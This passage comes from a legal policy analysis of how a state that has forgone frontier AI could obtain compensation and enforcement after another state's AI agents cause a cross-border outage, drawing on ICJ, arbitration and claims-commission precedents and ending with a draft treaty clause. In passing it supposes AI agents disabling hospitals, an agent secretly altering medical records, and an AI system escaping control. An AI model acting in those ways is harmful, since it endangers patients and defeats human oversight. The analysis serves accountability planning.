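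Congo claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. It took a survey estimate of 3.9 million "excess" deaths, meaning deaths above the normal rate, and rounded it up to 4 million. It then divided by ten for caution and took 45 per cent as Uganda's share. The Court replied that such surveys do not show which deaths Uganda caused. From other evidence, mainly United Nations reports, it estimated 10,000 to 15,000 deaths.

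Because the evidence proved serious harm but not its exact extent, the Court awarded a global sum for each of the three successful categories. It may do so in exceptional cases, "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence" and taking fairness into account. The Court followed the practice of other tribunals, which reduce their awards when they accept weaker proof for large groups of victims.

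The reduction seems to have been large. One of the Court's experts had suggested US$30,000 per death, which for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths would be US$300 million to US$450 million. The Court awarded US$225 million for deaths, injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and displaced people combined, without giving a breakdown.

The Court awarded nothing for damage to the national economy. Congo had based this claim on an economic model by two Oxford researchers, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Uganda hired them both, and they criticised how their work had been used, including Congo's assumption that the economy would have grown after 1998. The Court left open whether such losses can ever qualify for compensation, but held that Congo had neither proved that Uganda's conduct caused them nor provided a basis for even a rough estimate.

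Two smaller claims, for the national electricity company and for military property, failed because the government should have been able to produce the records.

### B's US$600 million

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that B has proved the breach and the origin of the outage, and that B's accounts show three things:

- US$5 million of the repair bill bought better equipment than B had before.
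- US$30 million of the spending on emergency care and cover was ordinary wages.
- Only US$35 million of the lost output appears as losses in the accounts of identified businesses, and the rest comes from an economic model.

| Type of loss | Claimed (US$ million) | Might survive (US$ million) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 40 | 30–35 | Invoices prove most of it, but the upgrades go beyond repair |
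| Emergency care and cover | 110 | 60–80 | Overtime and temporary staff count, but ordinary wages do not |
| Lost output | 450 | 0–35 | The model would probably fail, but some businesses might prove lost profits |
| **Total** | **600** | **90–150** | |

B would recover between 15 and 25 per cent of what it claimed. Costa Rica received 5 per cent and Congo 3 per cent, but B's bills are recent and mostly come from its own hospitals. If B kept poor records, its share could be much closer to Congo's. Many of the lost sales would have taken place a week later, once payments worked again, and the Trail arbitrators rejected lost business entirely. Each side would normally pay its own lawyers.

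B's list oddly omits patients who died or were injured. B should add them, but the Congo judgment shows that a rise in the national death rate would not be enough. B's doctors would need to review individual cases and explain, for example, that a patient died because an ambulance had to drive to a hospital two hours away. That would be painful, and some families might refuse to take part, but it would give the tribunal a much better reason to award a substantial sum.

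### Why money fails after a catastrophe

Reparation is supposed to restore, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the breach. Money can replace a damaged server but cannot undo a death. If an AI system escaped control altogether, there might be no government left to claim reparation or pay it.

Compensation also becomes less adequate well before that point. A larger disaster destroys more records, and thin evidence leads to a lower award. A larger disaster also does more damage to the economy as a whole, which is the kind of loss the Court has been least willing to compensate. B might therefore recover a smaller share of its losses after a six-month collapse than after a nine-day outage.

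The host state's ability to pay could also limit the award. The International Court of Justice was satisfied that Uganda could afford US$325 million in five yearly instalments, so it did not decide whether to reduce an award that a state cannot afford. A rich host state would find it hard to argue that it could not pay for one outage, but could perhaps argue this after an accident that disabled fifty countries.

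A tribunal may not add a punitive sum to make up for these gaps. If A expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm, compensation gives it too little reason to prevent accidents. For the worst risks, B should therefore put more effort into licensing duties and inspections that a court can enforce before any harm occurs.

In a separate opinion on climate change, Vice-President Julia Sebutinde listed remedies beyond cash, such as technology transfer, debt relief and rebuilding infrastructure. Judge Dalveer Bhandari suggested lump-sum awards and claims commissions under the United Nations. After a severe accident, B might value A's engineers and replacement systems more than money paid years later.

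### Agreed sums, caps and liability without fault

The assurance can set the amount of compensation in advance. Suppose it sets US$10 million for each day the national payment system is down and US$5 million for each day most hospitals are offline. For the nine-day outage, B would need to prove only the cause and the duration to receive US$135 million. The treaty could make this a minimum and let B claim more if it proves more, though A would probably want the sum to be final.

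A may also ask for a cap on its liability. A cap of US$500 million per accident would not affect B's probable award if B were the only victim, but if the same accident hit fifty forgoing states equally, each would get US$10 million. B should insist that the cap apply separately to each injured state, and that A lose it if A was reckless. Shipowners lose their cap for recklessness under the main international convention on oil spills from tankers.

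Liability without fault would help B most with causation, because B would no longer have to show what a careful regulator would have prevented. States have accepted this kind of liability for nuclear energy, oil pollution and space objects. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* contrasts these treaties with the climate negotiations, in which the major emitters refused stricter liability because they saw the harm as a necessary cost of industrial growth. A host state could easily make the same argument about AI.

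The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss offer a model that puts the developer first. Pemmaraju records that the UN General Assembly took note of them, but they are not binding. Under the principles:

- The operator of a hazardous activity should be liable without proof of fault.
- The operator should hold insurance or other financial security.
- The state where the activity takes place should make sure that more money is available if this is not enough.
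- Foreign victims should have access to that state's courts on the same terms as its own citizens.

If A had adopted these rules, B's hospitals could sue the developer in A's courts without proving that anyone was careless. Governments would not have to argue about A's regulators, and A would pay only if the developer and its insurer could not.

A could object that the principles do not cover B's outage. The Commission wrote them for activities that do harm through their physical consequences, such as a chemical leak, and excluded harm from economic policy. Software that disables a hospital falls somewhere between the two. B could point to the patients' physical injuries, but the lost bank transactions would be harder to include.

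The assurance should therefore restate the principles as duties and define damage to include the loss of essential digital services. It should also require A to make up any shortfall within a fixed period, because the principles say only that the state "should" ensure additional resources, which does not guarantee that a victim such as a hospital is paid.

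## When the responsible state refuses to appear, obey or pay

State A cannot stop State B's case by refusing to appear. But if A loses and does not pay, no international authority will seize its property. B then has to rely on political pressure, money that A set aside earlier, its own measures against A, or national courts.

### Deciding a case without the defendant

Under Article 53 of the ICJ's Statute, a claimant can ask the Court to decide in its favour if the other state does not appear, but the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. In 1991 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, referred to "frequent cases" of non-appearance in its resolution *Non-Appearance Before the International Court of Justice*. Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, names Kenya, Venezuela and Russia as states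 that have stayed away since the Nicaragua case.

An arbitration can also go ahead, provided the treaty lets somebody else appoint the missing arbitrators. When China and Russia refused to take part in law of the sea arbitrations brought by the Philippines and the Netherlands, the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the missing arbitrators. The Philippines and the Netherlands had to advance the absent states' share of the costs.

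If A did not appear, it would lose its chance to cross-examine B's doctors and challenge B's accounts. B would not get A's records, and the judges would probably test B's evidence harder because no opponent was there to do so. A clause that presumes fault when A withholds records is therefore most useful if A never appears.

State A could also argue its case without appearing. China did this in December 2014 by publishing a position paper, which the arbitrators treated as an objection to their jurisdiction, although they could not question anyone about it.

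### The Security Council and Nicaragua's judgment

Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges every member to comply with the ICJ's decisions in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply with a judgment, paragraph 2 lets the other party turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures but need not act. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, report that the Council has never taken such measures.

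The veto is a major obstacle to enforcing the Court's judgments through the Security Council. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain in some Council votes, but not in votes under Article 94, so a permanent member can veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself. Article 94(2) also covers only the Court's judgments, not arbitral awards. According to Sebutinde, the Council will not step in unless the breach is serious enough to threaten international peace. A refusal to pay for a nine-day outage is very unlikely to meet that threshold.

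After losing the argument over jurisdiction in the case Nicaragua brought against it, the United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part. The Court carried on, heard five witnesses for Nicaragua, and in June 1986 ordered the United States to stop its unlawful acts and make reparation. If the two states could not agree on an amount, the Court would set it later.

On 31 July 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members supported. In October it vetoed another, which Security Council Report's *S/18428* describes as a call for full and immediate compliance. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the American delegate told the Council that nothing in the Charter could "create consent to jurisdiction where none exists" and mentioned that President Reagan had just signed a law providing more aid to the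 rebels. The UN General Assembly's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986) then called for compliance, but the Assembly cannot compel it.

Nicaragua submitted its arguments on the amount of reparation in March 1988, and the United States did not answer. In 1990 a Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington took office. In September 1991 it renounced all further right of action, and the ICJ's order in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991) records that the United States "welcomed" this. The Court never set the amount. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* notes that Nicaragua's letter cited agreements with the United States on Nicaragua's economic, commercial and technical development. The judgment may have helped Nicaragua obtain these agreements, though Washington might well have helped the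 new government anyway.

### China, Russia and India

In July 2016 the arbitrators in the South China Sea case ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond its zones under the law of the sea. China called the award null and void. Ten years later its embassy in Manila was still using those words, according to AP's *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (2026). ANI's *On tenth anniversary, China sprays invective over South China Sea ruling* reports that fourteen countries and the European Union reaffirmed the award in July 2026. On 20 July, Chinese coast guards attacked a Philippine navy boat with wooden sticks.

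The award has still had some use. It gives the Philippines' allies a common legal position, and Webb notes that China has occasionally let Filipino fishers return to Scarborough Shoal. But the Philippines wanted China to change its conduct at sea, and China mostly has not.

The *Arctic Sunrise* case ended better. Russia ignored the order to release the Greenpeace ship, but it freed the people on board under its own amnesty in December 2013 and released the ship the next year. In July 2017 the arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, and in May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million. Recovering half the award after almost two years is a decent result against an absent defendant, but the sum was small for Russia, and the settlement let it pay without accepting that the arbitrators had been right.

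India's dispute with Pakistan is over the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan began an arbitration about Indian hydroelectric plants in 2016. India did not appoint its two arbitrators, saying the tribunal was improperly constituted, so only five of the seven members sat. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and declared the whole treaty "in abeyance".

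The arbitrators held in June 2025 that India could not end their power over a pending case by suspending the treaty. In August they ruled on the treaty's limits on Indian plants. India rejected both decisions. If A likewise suspended the assurance, B could probably keep its tribunal and obtain an award, but A would have stopped sending incident reports and admitting inspectors, and an award would not make it resume.

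### How often states comply

Governments carry out most judgments, so the four refusals above are not typical. But the counts depend heavily on which cases a researcher includes and how much they accept as compliance.

Garay and colleagues cite a study by Colter Paulson that found full compliance fell after 1987. Webb counted more recent judgments and compared them with decisions under the law of the sea convention. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers the ICJ and its predecessor.

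| Decisions counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ decisions, 1946 to 1987 | 80 per cent fully obeyed | Paulson, in Garay and colleagues |
| ICJ decisions, 1987 to 2004 | 60 per cent fully obeyed | Paulson, in Garay and colleagues |
| 20 final ICJ judgments over about a decade | 5 fully obeyed, 4 partly, 4 not at all; 5 required nothing | Webb |
| 15 final decisions under the law of the sea convention | 14 obeyed | Webb |
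| 29 decisions on territory, rivers and maritime issues | 25 carried out, 3 after an appeal, 1 not | *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions* |
| ICJ provisional measures | About 50 per cent obeyed, and falling | Matei Alexianu, in Garay and colleagues |

Webb's categories cover only 18 of the 20 judgments. The 14 law of the sea decisions counted as obeyed apparently include *Arctic Sunrise*, where Russia paid half. The five ICJ judgments counted as obeyed include the one against Uganda, because it paid its first instalment.

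These figures are probably too optimistic for B. Many of the cases are boundary disputes, in which both states needed a settled line and often agreed to go to court. Paulson found that states willing to appear are also more likely to comply, and A might not appear. By 2022 the Court had set the amount of compensation in four cases, against Albania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nicaragua and Uganda, none of them a great power. Albania agreed to pay US$2 million for the *Corfu Channel* damage only in 1992, more than forty years late.

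Even a government that wants to comply may be unable to. After the Court ruled for Mexico in a case about Mexican citizens on death row, President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the judgment. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the judgment nor the President's instruction bound them, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. If A's constitution works similarly, B should ask A to enact the necessary domestic law before the assurance takes effect.

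The wording of a judgment matters too. Webb describes how, after the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels, Colombia argued that it had never been told to leave Nicaraguan waters. B should therefore ask for a judgment that sets a sum and a payment date and names the AI systems its orders cover.

States comply with the reporting duties in provisional measures orders far more often than with the substantive ones. Völkerrechtsblog puts compliance with duties to report at 100 per cent. The reports used to be secret, but in January 2026 the Court published all twelve of Myanmar's, and an amended rule makes such reports public from 2 February 2026 (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, 2026). So if B obtains an order to preserve the agents' logs, it should also ask for monthly reports. A might still lose the logs, but it would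 have to account for them publicly, and a false report would embarrass it if a whistleblower or an investigating committee contradicted it.

### Money that is already set aside

A's cooperation would matter much less to B if the money were out of A's control before the accident. The best-known precedent comes from the Tehran hostage crisis, when the United States froze about US$12 billion of Iranian assets in 1979. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran freed the hostages, the United States released much of the money, and the two states created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague to decide claims that included those of American companies against Iran.

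US$1 billion of the Iranian money went into a security account at a Dutch bank, which could use it only to pay awards to American claimants. Whenever the balance fell below US$500 million, Iran had to top it up to that level. The bank paid the companies that won, so they did not have to find Iranian property. Claimants received more than US$2 billion in this way.

Iran followed the replenishment rule for about a decade, then stopped topping up the account in late 1992. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach ever since, but said only that it expected Iran to comply. By then most private American claimants had been paid, so the deposit had protected them better than Iran's promise to replenish it.

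The United States could insist on this arrangement because it already held Iran's money. B holds no assets of A's, so its chance to ask for a deposit is when it agrees to forgo frontier AI. If B expects to prove losses of US$90 million to US$150 million in a case like the nine-day outage, a deposit of US$150 million would cover one such accident. Fifty states that forgo frontier AI would need fewer than fifty deposits unless one accident hit all of them at once, which is a real possibility with widely used software.

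Compensation can also come from a revenue stream. The Security Council held Iraq liable for its invasion of Kuwait and in 1991 set up the UN Compensation Commission, funded from Iraqi oil exports. The share was up to 30 per cent at first, then 25, then 5 after the American-led invasion of 2003, and 3 at the end. Claimants asked for US$352.5 billion. The Commission awarded US$52.4 billion, about 15 per cent, to roughly 1.5 million claimants, and made the last payment in January 2022.

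Iraq was a defeated state under Security Council sanctions, and nobody could impose such a scheme on the United States or China. But a host state could accept a levy as part of the assurance. If developers in A earned US$300 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise US$300 million a year. The levy would have to go directly to a third state or an international bank, because A could stop it during a quarrel with B if it passed through A's treasury.

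Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, studies how pooled compensation of this kind might work for AI harm that crosses borders. Tran looks at vaccine injury schemes, financial rescues and environmental regimes, but the nuclear model is the most detailed. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, the operator of a plant is liable without fault, and payment comes in layers:

- at least €700 million from the operator's private insurance
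- at least €500 million from the state where the plant is
- at least €300 million from the member states together

Tran also sets out the difficulties. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A small company that adapts someone else's model could not bear the liability of a nuclear operator, and it is hard to say which company in the chain should bear it. Public backing could leave taxpayers covering the losses while developers keep the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes any common fund harder to negotiate. For these reasons, Tran proposes no particular institution.

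States that forgo frontier AI can already argue that the host states should fund every layer of compensation. States with little or no nuclear industry objected to sharing the risk of other countries' reactors, and State B has a stronger objection because it gave up frontier AI by treaty. Time limits are also a danger. The nuclear conventions bar most property claims after ten years, which seems generous for an outage but too short when an agent has altered medical records without anyone noticing.

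### What B may do itself

If A owes B money and will not pay, B may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach B's obligations to A but which the law excuses as a response to A's breach. B could suspend tariff concessions, for example, or stop protecting the patents and copyrights of A's companies. The International Law Commission's articles set the limits:

- B must first call on A to comply, announce the measures and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if delay would defeat its rights.
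- The measures may target only A, must aim at making A comply, and should be reversible as far as possible.
- They must be in proportion to the injury.
- They may not involve force, or violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats.

B must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can issue binding orders. This rule does not protect a state that fails to carry out the dispute procedure in good faith, so if A boycotted the tribunal, B would remain free to use countermeasures.

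B takes countermeasures at its own risk, because they are unlawful if judges later find that A broke no promise. B can be no surer that judges will find them proportionate. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, Czechoslovakia answered Hungary's breach of a treaty by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the river's flow on their shared border, and the ICJ found this disproportionate in 1997.

Small states also have little to withhold. In 2007 arbitrators at the World Trade Organization let Antigua and Barbuda suspend American intellectual property rights worth US$21 million a year, because the United States would not open its market to online gambling from abroad. Final authorisation came in 2013, but a decade later Antigua had still not suspended any rights and the United States had not given way. Antigua's economy is so small that it risks more harm from provoking the United States than it could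 cause by suspending those rights.

### Whether C may take countermeasures

Fifty forgoing states acting together would put more pressure on the responsible state. Whether C may join them is disputed, even if it has standing to sue. In 2001 the Commission found too little state practice to decide the point, and its Article 54 only leaves room for "lawful measures" by uninjured states.

Garay and colleagues argue that C may take countermeasures to enforce an ICJ judgment. They reason that because the Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, states need a working peaceful alternative, and every state is harmed when one defies the Court. The duty to obey a judgment would then be owed to all states, and any of them could enforce it. One obstacle is that, under the Court's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties to the case. Garay and colleagues answer that the duty to comply can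 still be owed to others. Their argument is coherent, but no court has adopted it. It also concerns only ICJ judgments, so B could not simply rely on it for an arbitral award.

Cyber operations are the closest comparison to harm from AI systems, and governments disagree about whether states not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures in support of the victim. In 2019 Estonia said they may and France said they may not. Western states have frozen about US$300 billion of Russian central bank reserves since the invasion of Ukraine, but few of them have cited countermeasures as the legal basis.

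A wider right might not work in B's favour. Garay and colleagues themselves discuss the objection that powerful states would gain most. If any state may enforce duties owed to all, A and its allies could enforce them against a forgoing state they suspect of hiding a data centre. A treaty can deal with this by allowing joint measures only after a tribunal has found a breach and a deadline for payment has passed.

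### Suspending the promise to stay out of frontier AI

A entered the bargain to get B's promise, so B will consider withholding it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend or end a treaty because of the other side's material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The outage alone may not be a breach if A promised only due diligence. A's refusal to pay a final award is much easier to present as a material breach, particularly if the parties described compensation as essential in the treaty.

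Under a bilateral assurance, B can then suspend its promise, but it must normally notify A first and wait three months for objections. Article 60 gives B a narrower right in a treaty with many parties. As the specially affected state, B can suspend the treaty only between itself and A. That does not free B to build a frontier system, because B also promised C and all the other parties that it would stay out of frontier AI.

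To be released altogether, B would need either the agreement of all the parties except A or proof that A's breach radically changed every party's position. Failing to pay for one country's outage does not do that, though a host state's refusal to pay anyone might. Countermeasures do not solve the problem, because they excuse only breaches of duties owed to A. Without a special clause, B could therefore end up breaching its duties to forty-odd states that had done it no harm.

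Suspension is also poorly suited to AI development. A state that suspends a treaty must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's return to force. A state can raise customs duties and lower them again, but a trained model continues to exist and its weights may leak. If B trained a frontier system during the suspension and A paid the next day, B could delete its copy, but the other parties would have to trust that no other copy existed.

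If B left the treaty, its neighbours might be tempted to follow, which gives A a reason to pay. But B's threat to leave weakens as its expertise fades. To carry it out, B would need chips, engineers and probably a supplier, and the most likely supplier is a rival of A that would want something in return. Leaving would also add to the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce, including the danger to B's own hospitals, so a government that agreed to give up frontier AI because it feared the technology would be threatening to harm itself.

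Reversible steps would serve B better. The assurance could let B stop payments to the treaty's budget, suspend market access for A's AI companies and, after a year of non-payment, resume research below the frontier under continued inspection. Full release could require a joint decision of the forgoing states. A would still risk losing the whole bargain, but one unpaid award could not end it. B would also keep its access to the tribunal during a suspension. The ICJ held in 1972, in a case between India and Pakistan, that a state cannot disable a treaty's jurisdiction clause just by suspending the treaty.

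### Suing the developer in its home courts

B can also sue the developer instead of A, in a country where the developer has assets. Foreign states may sue in American courts, among others, and the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that India and other governments could claim treble damages from drug companies under antitrust law. A state that sues gives up its immunity against related counterclaims, so the developer could raise B's neglected security updates in a counterclaim.

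After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India passed a law giving its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and sued the company in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India as the more convenient place to try it. India claimed more than US$3 billion there and settled for US$470 million in 1989. B could face the same objection if it sues in A, but it has a better answer than India had, because the logs, the model and the engineers are all in A.

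Ordinary American law would make B prove negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards for AI can already matter here, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not only what was usual. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, though few tugs carried one. A radio cost little compared with the value of the lost cargo. B could similarly compare the cost of monitoring the agents with the harm from nine days without hospitals. But American negligence law often denies strangers compensation for purely economic loss, so B might again fail to recover its 450 million in lost output.

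The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would remove the need to prove negligence. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, drafted it as a model for legislators in July 2026. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of these:

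- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least US$1 billion in property damage

B's outage would qualify as disruption of infrastructure, although its US$600 million claim is below the property threshold. Victims could sue within six years of discovering the injury, and a developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own. The law would not cover an older or smaller model, however much harm it did.

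B would also need a strict liability law that expressly covers harm in other countries and claims by their governments, because American courts generally presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless its text provides otherwise. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the European Community and 26 of its member states could not recover from a tobacco company under American racketeering law without showing an injury inside the United States. In 2025 the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Congress had shielded the industry by statute in 2005. A could do the same for its AI developers soon after an accident, so the assurance should forbid it.

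B's other option is to sue the developer in B's own courts and seize whatever the company owns there. If that is not enough, B must ask courts elsewhere to enforce the judgment, and they will look closely at how B's judges reached it. Chevron has resisted enforcement of an Ecuadorian pollution judgment of about US$9.5 billion since 2014, when an American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained it by fraud.

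### Suing the host state

Suing A itself in national courts is much less promising. If A is the United States, B's hospitals could not sue it there for negligent supervision, because the statute that allows negligence claims against the American government excludes those arising in a foreign country. In B's courts, A would plead state immunity. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their own soil, but a 2004 UN convention, not yet in force, limits it to cases where the person responsible was present in the country, and A's regulators were not in B.

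If B's judges ignored A's immunity, A could sue B. The ICJ held in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. Two years later Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to the ruling, because doing so would have left the victims without a remedy. Germany sued again in April 2022. The next day Italy set up its own fund to compensate the victims, although the Italian state had not committed the crimes.

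Missouri's default judgment against China in March 2025 rested on commercial hoarding, not failed regulation, so it does not offer a way round these obstacles. As in the ICJ, the judge still had to find the evidence satisfactory before ruling. But because China did not appear, nobody contested Missouri's estimate of its lost revenue, which the court trebled under antitrust law to about US$24 billion.

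Missouri said it would try to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland. American law lets a creditor seize a foreign state's property only if it is in commercial use in the United States, and land owned by a private Chinese company does not normally count as the state's. In December 2025 Missouri disclosed that the city of Wuhan and two Chinese research bodies had sued it in a Wuhan court for about US$50 billion. B would have more to fear from a retaliatory suit like this than Missouri does.

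A could waive its immunity in the assurance. B should ask for separate waivers for lawsuits and for seizure of property, since consent to the first does not usually include consent to the second. Even with both, B could not seize embassies or military property, and probably could not seize central bank reserves unless the waiver named them. B would be better off if the assurance listed particular commercial assets that B may seize if A leaves an award unpaid.

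## Which dispute mechanism to write into an assurance

Chasing A's commercial property through national courts is a slow way to collect a debt, and B can do little to speed it up after an accident. B's best opportunity is the negotiation, when A still wants something from it. The drafters can choose among five mechanisms:

- a clause that gives the ICJ jurisdiction
- arbitration that either state can start alone
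- a standing claims commission that pays from money A has already deposited
- a council of governments, with technical staff
- a promise to arbitrate after an accident

For each mechanism, B should ask whether A can withdraw its consent after the harm, how fast the mechanism works, whether it can obtain the technical evidence, whether C can use it, whether there is money to collect, and whether a powerful host state would accept it. A mechanism that does well on everything else is useless if no host state will sign it, and the two most likely host states are the United States and China.

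### What the United States and China accept now

Neither government appears to have said whether it would accept binding settlement of disputes over AI accidents, so B's negotiators have to infer each one's position from how it treats other courts.

Since the United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, other states have sued it there under individual treaties, and it has left some of those treaties in response. WIC News' *U.S. pulled out of international accords, says U.N. world court 'politicized'* reports that in 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, announced a review of every agreement that might still expose the country to binding ICJ jurisdiction. The present administration has also left several international arrangements, and *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States* notes that Trump had already withdrawn from the World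 Health Organization and the Paris Agreement during his first term.

The strongest recent US hostility has been toward the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In July 2026 Washington announced a campaign to press other countries to leave the ICC, according to Africanews' *'Threat to US sovereignty': Washington launches campaign to dismantle ICC* (2026). The United States never joined the court, and the Justice Department argued in a press release that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it. That argument would not apply to an assurance the United States had signed. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "so-called international law", which suggests little enthusiasm for a new tribunal.

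The United States is much more willing to use international courts when another state is the defendant. It was one of more than 100 states that took part in the climate advisory proceedings (Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries’ Climate Obligations* (2025)). In March 2026 it filed a declaration of intervention in South Africa's genocide case against Israel (NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026)). In July it joined thirteen other governments in urging the parties to abide by the South China Sea award (Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026)).

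On 12 July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the award "a worthless piece of paper" (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). It said that China accepts no "imposed solution" on territory or sea boundaries and prefers to negotiate with the countries directly concerned. It also accused the arbitrators of violating the principle of state consent, because China had excluded boundary disputes in 2006.

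China's refusal covers only disputes over territory and sea boundaries. In trade, China belongs to a group of World Trade Organization members that accept binding arbitration of appeals. An AI accident is not a territorial dispute, though Beijing could well treat access to its data centres as a national security matter. China would probably also remember that it joined the law of the sea convention, relied on its exceptions, and was still taken to arbitration.

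Great powers have long preferred to choose which disputes go to court. Vermeer and Akande describe the optional clause as a compromise between smaller states that wanted compulsory jurisdiction and leading powers that wanted to decide case by case. Neither of the two great powers is therefore likely to accept a broad ICJ clause, but either might accept a private procedure that covers only AI accidents, lets it help choose who decides, and limits what it can lose.

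### The five mechanisms compared

| Test | ICJ clause | Default arbitration | Commission with prepaid fund | Council | Promise to arbitrate later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent outlasts the harm | Yes, if the clause is in the main text | Yes, if an outsider can appoint missing arbitrators | Yes, and the money has already left A | Of little use if A has a veto | No |
| Speed | Orders in weeks, judgment in two to seven years | Months to appoint arbitrators, then perhaps two to four years | Months | Days for an answer | Years, if ever |
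| Technical evidence | Weak, since the Court seldom appoints experts | Good, if engineers can sit and hearings are private | Fair, since it needs only the cause and duration | Best, if inspectors already work in A | Whatever A agrees to |
| Open to C | Yes, if the duties are collective | Yes, if the treaty provides for it | Only for C's own losses | Yes, to complain | No |
| Money within reach | No | No, unless A waives immunity | Yes, up to the deposit | No | No |
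| Acceptable to a powerful host state | Least | Perhaps, for a narrow subject | Perhaps, with a cap and no admission of fault | Likely, if A has a vote | Almost certainly |

The best argument for the ICJ is that it already has judges and rules, so A cannot obstruct a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. A judgment against A would also influence other governments more than a ruling by three little-known arbitrators. States use the Court more than they once did. Vermeer and Akande count 62 contentious cases in its first 45 years and 88 in the next 29. But B would wait years for a judgment, and no one could enforce it if A were a permanent member of the Security Council.

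Arbitration handles secret evidence better. The states can choose a software engineer as one of the arbitrators, hold hearings in private and allow only one arbitrator to read the most sensitive files. Arbitration can also go ahead without the defendant, as it did in cases against Russia and China. Its weakness is that A may not pay an award made against it.

A claims commission with a prepaid fund removes A's chance to refuse when refusing is most tempting. It could also suit A, because A would know roughly what an accident costs and no judge would examine its regulators in public. For the same reasons, the fund does nothing to make A regulate its developers better. A host state that regards the deposit as a fee for accidents may even become more careless.

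A council is probably the best of the five mechanisms for stopping an accident. It might act while the agents are still running, and its inspectors would already know the laboratories. Scholefield and colleagues propose something similar, an international network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development when the risk is unacceptable. No court would order such a pause before harm had occurred.

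But the council's evidence would be weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly alter how a model performs. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A council of governments could easily interpret such results politically.

A promise to arbitrate later has the advantage that A will sign it. The two states can then design a tribunal to suit the accident, as Canada and the United States did for the Trail smelter. B may also have to accept such a promise to get inspections or incident reports into the same treaty. But of the 150 contentious cases that Vermeer and Akande count at the ICJ, states brought only 18 jointly. States usually bring a case jointly when both want an answer, and after the outage only B would want one.

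None of the five mechanisms is good enough alone, but their weaknesses differ. A council's inspectors are quick and can see the evidence, a fund has money, and arbitration still binds A after A has lost interest. A drafter can combine the mechanisms and leave out the parts that A could block.

### A layered clause

The draft below is for a treaty that already contains A's promises, the wording that gives C standing, and a schedule of fixed daily sums for lost services.

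> 1. A Party that learns that an AI system run in its territory may have harmed another Party shall tell that Party within three days. A Party that believes it has suffered such harm may notify the other, which shall within 24 hours order everyone who holds relevant records to preserve them.
> 2. A standing panel of experts, whom the Parties choose in advance, shall have access to the records and the system within ten days of the notice. Within 60 days of the notice it shall report what caused the harm and whether it could happen again.
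> 3. A standing emergency arbitrator may, within 72 hours of a request, order a Party to restrict the system or protect evidence, even if that Party does not reply.
> 4. Any Party may start arbitration 30 days after giving notice of a dispute. If the other Party appoints no arbitrator within a further 30 days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration shall appoint one. The award binds both Parties.
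> 5. The claimant may go to the International Court of Justice instead if both Parties have agreed to this in advance, or if no tribunal is sitting four months after the claimant started arbitration.
> 6. If the experts find that a system run in a Party's territory probably caused the harm, the fund shall pay the fixed daily sums from that Party's deposit within 30 days. Payment is not an admission of fault, and the tribunal shall deduct it from any later award.
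> 7. No Party may make a reservation to this Article.
> 8. Withdrawal or expiry does not affect claims over earlier accidents or breaches. A Party may bring such claims for five years afterwards, and the deposit shall stay in the fund for that time.

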